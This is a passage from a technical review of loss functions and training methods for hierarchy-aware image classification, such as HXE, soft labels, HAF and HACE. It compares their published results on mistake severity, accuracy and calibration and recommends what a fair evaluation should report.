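Soft labels are probability distributions over the classes. Two older methods instead represent each class as a vector, with similar classes close together, and train the network to map each photograph near the vector for its label. The network can then assign a new photograph to the class with the nearest vector.

In *DeViSE*, Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013) took the vectors from text instead of a taxonomy. They first learned a vector for each class name from unlabelled text, using a method that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. They then took a trained image classifier, replaced its softmax layer with a mapping into the space of word vectors, and trained it with a ranking loss. This loss penalises the network when its output is closer to a wrong label's vector than to the right label's.

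Frome and colleagues wanted a network to make more reasonable mistakes and to name things that had no labelled photographs. Any word in the text has a vector, so the network can in principle output the name of a class it has never seen. But words can appear in similar contexts without naming similar things, so "husky" and "sled", for example, might end up closer than a taxonomy would put them. The method also needs class names that appear often enough in the text. Bertinetto and colleagues left it out of their tests on iNaturalist-19 because the text source didn't cover that dataset's class identifiers.

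Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, calculated the vectors directly from a tree. Their main interest was image search. A search with a photograph of an orange should return other oranges first and then other fruit, rather than orange tulips.

Their vectors all have length 1, and the dot product of any two is 1 minus the distance $d$ used for soft labels. In the example tree, the dot product must be 0.5 for two classes in the same group and 0 for a dog and a vehicle. The algorithm places the first class along one axis. For each later class, it solves for the coordinates that give the right dot products with the classes already placed, and then uses a new axis to bring the length up to 1:

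- Husky: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- Beagle: (0.5, 0.866, 0, 0)
- Motorcycle: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- Truck: (0, 0, 0.5, 0.866)

The loss is 1 minus the dot product of the network's output and the vector for the label. For a husky photo, the loss is 0.5 if the output equals the vector for beagle and 1 if it equals the vector for motorcycle.

With unlimited data, this loss has a neat connection to the minimum-risk rule, which we derived in the same way as the result for soft labels. For photographs with label shares $q$, the best output points in the direction of the average label vector, $\sum_j q_j \varphi_j$, where $\varphi_j$ is the vector for class $j$. The nearest class is then the one with the largest dot product:

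$$\varphi_k \cdot \sum_j q_j \varphi_j = \sum_j q_j \big(1 - d(k,j)\big) = 1 - \sum_j q_j\, d(k,j)$$

This is exactly the class with the lowest expected LCA height. For the blurry photograph, it is truck.

Barz and Denzler also tested a version with a softmax layer on top of the vectors and ordinary cross-entropy added to the loss with a weight of 0.1. Bertinetto and colleagues used this version in their comparison, so the exact match with the minimum-risk rule doesn't hold in their tests.

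### A separate softmax for each group

In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) changed the network itself. They wanted to train a detector, a system that finds objects in a photograph and draws a box around each one, on two datasets at once. COCO had boxes but only general labels such as "dog", while ImageNet had detailed labels such as "Norfolk terrier". One softmax over all the labels wouldn't work, because it treats "dog" and "Norfolk terrier" as mutually exclusive.

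Their network gives a score to every node of the tree and applies a separate softmax to each set of siblings. In the example tree, one softmax divides the probability between dog and vehicle, another between husky and beagle, and a third between motorcycle and truck. The probability of husky is again $p(\text{dog}) \times p(\text{husky} \mid \text{dog})$. The tree for the 1,000 ImageNet classes had 1,369 nodes, and the extra nodes lowered top-1 accuracy by only one percentage point, to 71.9%.

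The design came from earlier work on language. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) credits Morin and Bengio with introducing this kind of tree to neural language models, where its main advantage was speed. With a binary tree, calculating the probability of one word out of a million takes about 20 decisions instead of a million scores.

The tree lets a detector learn from incomplete labels. If an object is labelled only "dog", training adjusts the predictions that lead to "dog" but not the prediction of breed. To make a prediction, the detector follows the most probable branch down the tree until the probability falls to a threshold, so it can output "dog" when no breed is probable enough.

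Using separate softmaxes does not penalize distant mistakes more heavily. The penalties along the path add up to $-\ln p(\text{dog}) - \ln p(\text{husky} \mid \text{dog})$, which is ordinary cross-entropy, or HXE with $\alpha = 0$. The separate softmaxes do change which scores training adjusts. If a husky photo gets 0.6 for husky and 0.4 for motorcycle, training a standard network lowers the motorcycle score. With separate softmaxes, training lowers the vehicle score and raises the dog score, but leaves the motorcycle score unchanged.

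HXE can also work with this kind of network. Bertinetto and colleagues tried both versions and got better results from a standard network, where each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. The standard network also doesn't need the tree after training.

### Turning WordNet into a tree

HXE and the separate softmaxes both require each node to have a single parent, but WordNet often gives a concept several. For example, it lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Barz and Denzler also need a tree, because multiple parents can produce distances that no set of points in space can satisfy. WordNet puts "golf cart" under both "vehicle" and "golf equipment", which makes it similar to cars and to golf balls, although cars and golf balls aren't similar to each other.

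Redmon and Farhadi started with the concepts that had only one path to the root, then added each remaining concept by the path that required the fewest new nodes. Bertinetto and colleagues kept the longest path for each class, because it made the most distinctions, and removed inner nodes with only one child. These choices affect training because a longer path moves a class deeper into the tree and lowers the weight HXE gives to its final distinction.

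Bertinetto and colleagues also had to correct the top of their tree. WordNet treats "sphere" and "sign" as abstract concepts, which put bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights in a different branch from all the other classes. They moved these three classes in with the physical objects. Otherwise, HXE would have given its largest weight to distinguishing these three classes from the rest.

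## Do HXE and soft labels reduce severe mistakes?

At strong settings, HXE and soft labels make a network's average mistake less severe, but mostly because the network makes many more mild mistakes. Accuracy falls, and the number of severe mistakes changes little. At weak settings, the results are close to those of ordinary training.

### The original comparison

Bertinetto and colleagues compared both losses with plain cross-entropy, Barz and Denzler's class vectors, and Redmon and Farhadi's separate softmaxes on tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19. They also included DeViSE, but only on tieredImageNet-H. For every method, they started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for another 200,000 steps.

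The table gives their test results for one mild and one strong setting of each new loss. Raising $\alpha$ in HXE or lowering $\beta$ in soft labels gives the tree more influence.

| Test bed and loss | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, cross-entropy | 31.58 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H, HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31 | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| tieredImageNet-H, HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24 | 6.58 | 2.45 |
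| tieredImageNet-H, soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| tieredImageNet-H, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29 | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy | 44.04 | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist-19, HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist-19, HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06 | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| iNaturalist-19, soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist-19, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54 | 2.10 | 1.16 |

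Per 10,000 photographs from tieredImageNet-H, the cross-entropy network makes 3,158 mistakes, and their LCA heights add up to about 22,000. The network trained with HXE at $\alpha = 0.5$ makes 3,724 mistakes, with a total height of about 24,500. Its mistakes are about 6% milder on average, but it makes 18% more of them, so the total severity is about 11% higher. Strong soft labels have a similar effect.

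The three older methods fared no better on tieredImageNet-H. Their severities (6.69 to 6.94) were slightly lower than cross-entropy's, but their errors (34% to 42%) and distance@1 were higher. When Bertinetto and colleagues plotted all the methods and settings together, distance@1 rose almost linearly with top-1 error. They concluded that accuracy and performance on the hierarchical measures were in tension.

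The mild settings did better on iNaturalist-19, where both losses lowered distance@1 from 1.07 to 1.03, a drop of about 4% in total severity, while the error stayed at 44%. Soft labels also improved the ranking, lowering distance@20 from 2.87 to 2.29. On tieredImageNet-H the mild settings did not lower distance@1.

### How extra mild mistakes lower the average

Karthik and colleagues objected that a network can improve its mistake severity just by getting more photographs slightly wrong.

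The invented counts below show the problem. Each network classifies 1,000 photographs. A mild mistake has height 1, and a severe one has height 3.

| Network | Mild mistakes | Severe mistakes | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| With extra mild mistakes | 200 | 100 | 30 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| With fewer mild mistakes | 50 | 100 | 15 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
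| With severe mistakes made mild | 150 | 50 | 20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

The second network makes as many severe mistakes as the original and 100 extra mild ones. Nobody would prefer it, yet its mistake severity is lower, because adding mistakes that are milder than the average lowers the average.

The lower average mistake height for HXE at $\alpha = 0.5$ does not show that any existing mistake became milder. The published averages would also result if HXE left every mistake of the cross-entropy network unchanged and added 566 new ones per 10,000 photographs, with a mean height of 4.4 compared with 6.97 for the original mistakes.

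Karthik and colleagues retrained the networks and counted the mistakes at each height. As they raised $\alpha$ or lowered $\beta$, the number of mild mistakes grew, while the number of severe ones stayed roughly the same as with cross-entropy.

Garg and colleagues reran the methods a year later and found an extreme case. On iNaturalist-19, soft labels at $\beta = 4$ had the lowest mistake severity of any method they tested, 1.82 compared with 2.39 for cross-entropy. But the soft-label network misclassified 75% of the photographs, while the cross-entropy network misclassified 36%.

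### Mild settings against stronger baselines

The small gain on iNaturalist-19 needs a different explanation, because the error there did not rise. The gain disappeared when other researchers trained the cross-entropy network better.

Karthik and colleagues cropped the training images from the original photographs instead of first shrinking them to a fixed size, which improved accuracy. Garg and colleagues also searched for better training settings for each method. The table compares cross-entropy with mild soft labels ($\beta = 30$) on iNaturalist-19 in all three studies. We calculated the severities for Karthik and colleagues from their accuracy and distance@1.

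| Study and loss | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertinetto and colleagues, cross-entropy | 44.0 | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Bertinetto and colleagues, soft labels | 44.0 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Karthik and colleagues, cross-entropy | 40.4 | 2.38 | 0.96 |
| Karthik and colleagues, soft labels | 41.8 | 2.33 | 0.98 |
| Garg and colleagues, cross-entropy | 36.4 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
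| Garg and colleagues, soft labels | 41.7 | 2.32 | 0.97 |

In every study, the soft-label network has 2% to 3% lower mistake severity than plain cross-entropy. But in the two later studies it also makes more mistakes and has a higher distance@1. Between the first study and the last, better training lowered the distance@1 of plain cross-entropy by 0.20, five times the reduction from soft labels in the first study.

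Karthik and colleagues also tried weaker soft labels, with $\beta$ from 50 to 200, in case 30 was still too strong. Distance@1 got slightly worse, at about 1.00, and accuracy stayed just below cross-entropy's.

The wide gap in Garg and colleagues' results may partly reflect the training algorithm. On iNaturalist-19 they used SGD for cross-entropy and Adam for soft labels and HXE, because each loss worked best with that algorithm. On tieredImageNet-H they used Adam throughout, and the mild settings of HXE and soft labels roughly tied with cross-entropy. Distance@1 was 2.15 for HXE at $\alpha = 0.1$ and for soft labels at $\beta = 30$, and 2.16 for cross-entropy.

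### Counting the severe mistakes directly

The supplement to Garg and colleagues' paper reports, for each level of the tree, the share of photographs for which the network's answer falls in the right group. These figures show more directly than any average whether HXE and soft labels reduce severe mistakes. An answer outside the right top-level group shares only the root with the true class, so it is the most severe kind of mistake.

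The table gives some of these figures for tieredImageNet-H as wrong answers per 10,000 photographs. Levels are counted down from the top of the taxonomy. The last two rows show results from applying the minimum-risk rule to the networks in the first two rows.

| Method | Wrong top-level group | Wrong third-level group | Wrong fifth-level group | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 193 | 483 | 2,038 | 3,060 |
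| HXE, α = 0.1 | 184 | 468 | 2,030 | 3,072 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 168 | 456 | 2,157 | 3,450 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 195 | 488 | 2,024 | 3,053 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 199 | 505 | 2,422 | 3,899 |
| Cross-entropy, minimum risk | 179 | 468 | 2,032 | 3,067 |
| HXE, α = 0.1, minimum risk | 175 | 454 | 2,035 | 3,080 |

Strong HXE slightly reduces the most severe mistakes. The network makes 25 fewer of them per 10,000 photographs than with cross-entropy, a drop of 13%, but it makes 390 more mistakes overall. The most severe mistakes affect only about 2% of photographs, so the change would be hard to see in a histogram. With strong soft labels, the network makes more mistakes at every level shown, including the top one.

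Whether HXE is better than cross-entropy depends on the penalties. Suppose a mistake outside the correct third-level group has a penalty of $P$, and any other mistake has a penalty of 1. Strong HXE makes 27 fewer mistakes outside the correct group than cross-entropy but 390 more mistakes in total, so its total penalty is lower only if $P$ is above about 15.

The minimum-risk rule offers a much better trade-off. Applied to the ordinary cross-entropy network, it avoids 14 of the most severe mistakes per 10,000 and adds only 7 mistakes overall. Combining it with mild HXE gives almost the same number of severe mistakes as strong HXE, with 370 fewer mistakes in total. Some of these differences are too small to rely on, since 10 per 10,000 is about 15 of the 15,200 test photographs, and Garg and colleagues gave no error ranges.

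On iNaturalist-19, strong HXE again reduced the most severe mistakes, from 248 to 219 per 10,000 photographs, but raised total mistakes from 3,644 to 4,545. Soft labels at $\beta = 4$ reduced the most severe mistakes further, to 211. The network trained with soft labels got the species wrong in three out of four photographs, but it got the top-level group right slightly more often than the cross-entropy network did.

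### What the losses do to the probabilities

Networks trained with soft labels also produce confidence scores that are far from their accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points, as Karthik and colleagues measured it before and after temperature scaling.

| Loss | tieredImageNet-H, before | tieredImageNet-H, after | iNaturalist-19, before | iNaturalist-19, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
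| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 | 4.32 | 1.42 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 3.95 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 6.25 | 3.28 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.05 | 4.79 | 34.64 | 16.63 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 58.99 | 10.92 | 24.53 | 17.20 |

Theory predicts this difference between HXE and soft labels, because only soft labels spread the target probability over several classes. With 608 classes and $\beta = 5$, the soft target gives the labelled class at most 20% of the probability. A network that matches its targets can therefore be at most 20% confident, even though networks trained at this setting classify about 60% of photographs correctly. A 59-point gap between accuracy and average confidence means that average confidence was only a few percent.

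Temperature scaling makes the network more confident in all its predictions, which closes most of the gap on tieredImageNet-H. It can't undo the blurring between particular classes, and the remaining gap is almost seven times as large as cross-entropy's.

Such probabilities are a poor basis for decisions. When Garg and colleagues applied the minimum-risk rule to the network trained with soft labels at $\beta = 4$ on tieredImageNet-H, its top-1 error rose from 39% to 83%. The same rule hardly changed the error of networks trained with HXE.

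### Training directly on a hierarchical score

A more direct approach than HXE or soft labels is to train the network to maximise a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Wu and colleagues tried this on text with fastText, a fast, simple text classifier. They wanted to recommend places, and sending someone who asked for a Thai restaurant to a Vietnamese one is a smaller mistake than sending them to a park.

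Their score, which they called the "win", adds up the probabilities of the true class and the groups that contain it, giving broader groups more weight. In the small tree of dogs and vehicles used earlier, the win for a husky is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{dog}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{husky})$$

A network that assigns a probability of 0.6 to husky and 0.4 to beagle has a win of 0.8. If it assigns the 0.4 to motorcycle instead, the win is 0.6.

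Maximising the win itself mostly failed. On a collection of encyclopedia articles about fish, the classifier put every article in the same class. This is probably because the win is a weighted sum of probabilities, so its gradient with respect to a class's score is proportional to that class's probability. If the true class starts with a probability near zero, training barely raises it, whereas cross-entropy's gradient is largest in that case.

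Wu and colleagues therefore also trained on $-\ln W$, which is ordinary cross-entropy if the tree has no groups. The table compares the two losses on four of their six datasets. On the other two, which had only 10 and 14 classes, the choice of loss made almost no difference.

| Dataset and loss | Average win | Right broad group (%) | Right class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, cross-entropy | 0.85 | 88 | 80 |
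| News articles, −ln W | 0.74 | 87 | 53 |
| News, one example per class, cross-entropy | 0.14 | 21 | 5 |
| News, one example per class, −ln W | 0.17 | 26 | 6 |
| Fish articles, cross-entropy | 0.27 | 38 | 6.5 |
| Fish articles, −ln W | 0.38 | 60 | 1.4 |
| Encyclopedia extracts, cross-entropy | 0.43 | 61 | 23 |
| Encyclopedia extracts, −ln W | 0.36 | 66 | 1 |

With 200,000 news articles for training, the hierarchical loss was worse on every measure, including the win, which it was designed to improve. But on the three datasets with only one training example per class, it put more articles in the right broad group. Severe mistakes, where an article was put in the wrong broad group, fell from 62% to 40% of the fish articles. However, a classifier trained only to name the broad group did at least as well on all three datasets.

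The formula helps explain why the classifier so often lost the ability to name the exact class. A network that is certain of the wrong breed in the right group has a loss of only $\ln 2 = 0.69$, whereas its cross-entropy would be infinite. The loss also distorts the probabilities. If 60% of a set of similar-looking photographs show huskies and 40% show beagles, the average of $-\ln W$ is lowest when the network gives husky a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.6.

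Wu and colleagues blamed the training procedure, which starts from random values and may get stuck before it finds a good solution. They concluded that their score was more useful for evaluating a classifier than for training one. Results from a simple text classifier may not carry over to image networks, but *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) reports a similar result for images. A hierarchical loss had little effect on the severity of mistakes when the researchers trained the whole network at once.

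### What a fair test should report

Karthik and colleagues recommended distance@1, a measure that can't improve when a network makes additional mild mistakes. Garg and colleagues objected that it favours whichever network makes fewer mistakes, however severe those mistakes are. In the table of invented counts, the network with fewer mild mistakes has a better distance@1 than the original, although it makes just as many severe ones.

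Real results show the same tendency, as they did in the 2010 ImageNet challenge. Across the methods Bertinetto and colleagues tested on tieredImageNet-H, the highest top-1 error was 32% above the lowest, but the highest mistake severity was only 6% above the lowest, so distance@1 mostly tracks accuracy. Garg and colleagues argued that a good method should lower total severity without making more mistakes.

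Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, add that distance@k ignores the order of the list, so a list of 20 classes gets the same distance@20 whether the right answer comes first or last. They propose a score, HOPS, that compares the network's ranking of the classes with the ideal ranking according to the tree. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the reverse ranking. HOPS accounts for order, but we still can't tell from a single number whether a network improved by making fewer mistakes or milder ones.

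The number of mistakes at each height does show this, and it can sometimes settle a comparison without any agreement about penalties. Let $N_h$ be the number of photographs on which the answer has an LCA height of at least $h$, and let $C(h)$ be the penalty for a mistake of height $h$, with $C(0) = 0$. The total penalty is

$$\sum_{h \ge 1} \big[C(h) - C(h-1)\big]\, N_h$$

If penalties never fall as height increases, no bracket is negative, so a network whose $N_h$ is no larger than another's at any height is at least as good under any such penalties. Compared with the original, the invented network whose severe mistakes became mild meets this condition, but the one with extra mild mistakes does not. When one network has fewer severe mistakes and the other has fewer mistakes overall, as with strong HXE and cross-entropy, which one is better depends on the penalties.

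A fair test of a taxonomy-aware loss should therefore report:

- Top-1 error and mistake severity together, which also give distance@1.
- The number of mistakes at each height, or the accuracy at each level of the tree.
- Results for a cross-entropy network that the researchers have tuned just as carefully, with and without the minimum-risk rule. A new loss has to beat that rule to justify the effort of retraining.
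- Several training runs from different random starting points. The error ranges in the original comparison came from five neighbouring checkpoints, so they understate how much results vary between runs.
- Calibration, if anyone will use the probabilities to make decisions.

*When Labels Have Structure* compares a newer loss with HXE, but its two main measures are top-1 and top-5 accuracy. The accuracy gains it reports don't show whether the remaining mistakes are less severe.

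## Have later training methods done better?

Some later methods have done modestly better. The best-tested is HAF, a 2022 method that cut the most severe mistakes by about a fifth on two of three datasets without raising top-1 error. On the third, tieredImageNet-H, it made almost no difference. Later studies report bigger effects, but they used small datasets or weak baselines, or measured accuracy instead of severity.

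### Training on coarse labels can hurt fine ones

A simple way to teach a network the taxonomy is to give it one classifier per level, all using the same features, and train it on the sum of their cross-entropies. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, tried this on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, which they grouped into 38 families and 13 orders using Wikipedia. They cared more about how useful the labels were than about how severe the mistakes were. When they asked 50 people with varying knowledge of birds to pick one label for each photograph, the participants chose the species only 36.4% of the time, the family 30.4% and the order 29.2%.

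The team began with two classifiers, one for the order and one for the family, and weighted their losses:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{order}} + b\,L_{\text{family}}$$

Giving the family loss more weight made the order classifier more accurate, but weighting the order loss more heavily reduced the family classifier's accuracy. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to look at small, local details to tell families apart, and those details also help it identify the order. Features that are good enough for identifying the order are less useful for finer distinctions.

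They then trained on all three levels. The table gives the accuracy of each level's classifier in percent.

| Network | Order | Family | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each level | 95.1 | 89.7 | 78.3 |
| One network, shared features | 95.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 |
| One network, features split by level | 95.6 | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| Split features, with finer ones reused for coarser levels | 96.4 | 90.4 | 78.0 |

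Sharing features lowered species accuracy by four points. Chang and colleagues recovered most of that loss by dividing the features into three parts, one for each classifier. In the last row, the coarser classifiers also use the finer parts as input, but training them doesn't change those parts.

Garg and colleagues think the same conflict explains why HXE and soft labels lose accuracy. Strong settings of HXE, for example, give coarse distinctions relatively more weight.

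The bird results don't measure severity, because each level has its own classifier. The network can name the right order and still name a species from a different order. Garg and colleagues later retrained the split-feature network and checked the answers of its finest classifier. On iNaturalist-19, mistake severity fell from 2.39 to 2.28 compared with cross-entropy, while top-1 error rose from 36.4% to 37.2%. On tieredImageNet-H, top-1 error rose from 30.6% to 33.5% and distance@1 worsened from 2.16 to 2.34. They attributed this to the splitting, which leaves fewer features per level as the tree gets deeper. Their networks had 600 features, so an even split across the 12 levels below the root leaves only 50 for telling 608 classes apart.

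### HAF: coarse classifiers without coarse cross-entropy

With hierarchy-aware features (HAF), Garg and colleagues try to keep the coarse classifiers without the drop in accuracy. HAF also has a classifier at every level of the taxonomy, but only the finest one trains with cross-entropy. Three more loss terms incorporate the taxonomy.

The consistency term makes each coarse classifier agree with the one below it. Suppose the finest classifier gives a photograph 0.5 for husky, 0.3 for beagle and 0.1 each for motorcycle and truck. Adding up within groups gives 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for vehicle, and this becomes the target $r$ for the group classifier. If the group classifier's own prediction $p$ is 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for vehicle, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average $m$:

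$$\text{JS}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k r_k \ln\frac{r_k}{m_k}$$

Here $m$ is 0.7 and 0.3, and the penalty is 0.024. Training lowers it by moving the two predictions toward each other. This term doesn't use the label, so if both classifiers misclassify a husky as a vehicle with the same probability, the penalty is zero, and only the rest of the loss can correct the mistake.

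The margin term pushes apart the group-level predictions for photographs from different groups, such as a husky and a truck. Each pair has a penalty of $\max(0,\, 3 - \text{JS})$. As defined above, the JS divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so no pair reaches the margin of 3 and the term keeps pushing every pair apart.

The geometric term applies to the classifiers' weight vectors, one for each class or group. HAF gives every vector a length of 1 and penalises a group's vector when it points in a different direction from the sum of its members' vectors. If the vector for husky is (1, 0) and the one for beagle is (0.6, 0.8), their sum points along (0.89, 0.45). A dog vector in that direction has no penalty, while one of (0, 1) has a penalty of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

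Garg and colleagues tested HAF on the two usual test beds and on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The table shows its results with and without the minimum-risk rule. The last column gives the number of answers per 10,000 photographs that fall outside the right top-level group, the most severe kind of mistake.

| Test bed and method | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Wrong top-level group |
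|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 22.27 | 2.35 | 288 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy, minimum risk | 22.23 | 2.31 | 273 |
| CIFAR-100, HAF | 22.27 | 2.24 | 229 |
| CIFAR-100, HAF, minimum risk | 22.31 | 2.23 | 225 |
| iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy | 36.44 | 2.39 | 248 |
| iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy, minimum risk | 36.51 | 2.33 | 238 |
| iNaturalist-19, HAF | 36.40 | 2.28 | 201 |
| iNaturalist-19, HAF, minimum risk | 36.48 | 2.25 | 198 |
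| tieredImageNet-H, cross-entropy | 30.60 | 7.05 | 193 |
| tieredImageNet-H, cross-entropy, minimum risk | 30.67 | 6.99 | 179 |
| tieredImageNet-H, HAF | 30.50 | 7.03 | 189 |
| tieredImageNet-H, HAF, minimum risk | 30.63 | 6.97 | 175 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, HAF makes about as many mistakes as cross-entropy but a fifth fewer of the most severe ones, which strong HXE and soft labels could not do. It also puts more answers in the right group at every intermediate level of the taxonomy, so it does at least as well as cross-entropy under any penalties that don't decrease as mistakes get more distant. On iNaturalist-19, the difference at the top level is about 190 of the 40,737 test photographs, too many to be chance.

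On tieredImageNet-H, the top-level difference is about six photographs. Distance@1 falls from 2.16 to 2.14, and the minimum-risk rule gives the same result without retraining.

Even where HAF works, adding Jain and colleagues' coarse network has worked better on both iNaturalist-19 and tieredImageNet-H. On iNaturalist-19, HAF lowers distance@1 from 0.87 to 0.83, while adding the coarse network lowered it to 0.76. However, Jain and colleagues' method requires running two networks on every photograph.

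Garg and colleagues also retrained the network without some of the terms. On CIFAR-100, most of the reduction in severity came from the geometric term. Adding only the consistency term to cross-entropy lowered severity from 2.37 to 2.36, and then adding the geometric term lowered it to 2.24. On iNaturalist-19, each term helped a little.

### Fixing the position of each class in advance

HAF encourages related classes to have similar weight vectors. In *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity*, Liang and Davis (2023) instead choose the vectors before training and keep them fixed.

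Their starting point is neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of ordinary classifiers. Each class's average feature vector lines up with its weight vector, and the classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two classes' vectors is $-1/(K-1)$, or −1/3 for four classes. A husky is as far from a beagle as from a truck, so this arrangement is a geometric version of the flat penalty.

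Liang and Davis replace it with a hierarchy-aware frame and add a loss based on cosine similarity that draws the features toward the frame. They report milder mistakes without lowering top-1 accuracy on several datasets, whose hierarchies range in height from 3 to 12.

It is difficult to make mistakes less severe without losing accuracy. Barz and Denzler also derived their class vectors from the tree. When Garg and colleagues retrained a network with these vectors on iNaturalist-19, it misclassified 63% of the photographs. Its mistakes had a severity of only 1.99, but its distance@1 was 1.24, much worse than cross-entropy's 0.87.

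### An output for every group

HACE (hierarchy-aware cross-entropy), the loss proposed in *When Labels Have Structure*, gives the network an output for every node of the tree, including groups such as dog. One softmax covers all of them. For a husky photo, it might assign these probabilities:

| Node | Own probability | Total with everything below it |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Beagle | 0.20 | 0.20 |
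| Dog | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Motorcycle | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vehicle | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Object | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The loss uses the totals in the last column, so a group always has at least as much probability as any of its members.

This way of adding up probabilities comes from cell biology. Cultrera di Montesano and colleagues published it in *Nature Computational Science* in 2026 as a loss for identifying cell types. Some cells in their training data have a general label such as "T cell", while others have the name of a subtype. With one-hot targets, an ordinary softmax would treat the two labels as mutually exclusive. Adding up the probabilities fixes this, and the targets don't need to change because the data contain labels at several levels.

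Photographs usually have only a class label, which would leave the outputs for groups without a target. HACE therefore also spreads the target up the tree. The labelled class keeps a share $d$, a node $j$ steps above it gets $d(1-d)^j$, and the root gets whatever is left. With $d = 0.6$, the target for a husky is 0.6 on husky, 0.24 on dog and 0.16 on object. The loss for the prediction above is

$$-0.6\ln 0.4 - 0.24 \ln 0.7 - 0.16\ln 1 = 0.64$$

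If beagle and motorcycle swap probabilities, the total for dog drops to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.67.

HACE is very close to HXE, although the two losses look different. In the small tree, HXE is also a weighted sum of $-\ln p(\text{husky})$ and $-\ln p(\text{dog})$, and setting its $\alpha$ to about 0.34 gives the two terms the same ratio of weights as HACE does here. The remaining difference is the 0.10 that the network gave to "dog" itself. Moving that probability to husky would lower the loss, so a perfectly trained network would assign none to "dog" itself.

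By our calculation, HACE also slightly favors deeper classes in uneven trees. The root's total is always 1, so any target placed there has no effect on training, and classes closer to the root lose more of their target to it. For example, suppose two classes are related only through the root, one four steps below it and the other three. With $d = 0.2$, the shares of their targets that still affect training are 0.59 and 0.49. For photographs equally likely to have either label, the loss is lowest when the network gives the deeper class a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5.

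### What the HACE results show

*When Labels Have Structure* reports results for six network designs trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of aircraft photographs, and NABirds, which has 555 classes of North American birds. HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and its average gain across all 18 was 4.66 percentage points.

The comparison gives HACE some advantages. Each figure is the best of six runs for HACE but the best of four for cross-entropy. HACE did worse than cross-entropy in three cases, all with ResNet-34, which was also the most accurate cross-entropy network on both aircraft and birds. ResNet-50 is a larger network from the same family, but when trained with cross-entropy it was 12 points less accurate than ResNet-34 on birds. That training probably went badly, which would make the result easier for HACE to beat.

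Plain label smoothing, which ignores the tree, fixes much of the problem. The table gives top-1 accuracy on NABirds in percent.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, smoothed | HXE, α = 0.5 | HACE | HACE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30.4 | 40.3 | 0.5 | 50.7 | 59.5 |
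| ViT-B/16 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 29.2 | 17.5 |
| Swin-T | 41.5 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 47.1 |

HXE and smoothed cross-entropy both beat unsmoothed HACE for ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Swin-T. When cross-entropy and HACE both use smoothing, HACE is ahead for four of the six networks. It leads by 1 to 4 points for the ResNets and by 19 points for ConvNeXt-T, which did poorly with most of the losses and failed completely with HXE.

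In another experiment, the team froze the features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, and trained only a final layer on top. HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy on all three datasets, with 59.0% against 53.9% on aircraft and 85.0% against 83.5% on birds. But the best HACE runs used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times the recommended one, to make up for the smaller target on the labelled class. The cross-entropy runs never went above the recommended rate, and their accuracy was still rising as they approached it, so larger steps might have closed part of the gap. On birds, their accuracy was 68.7% at a fifth of the recommended rate, 78.6% at half and 83.5% at the full rate.

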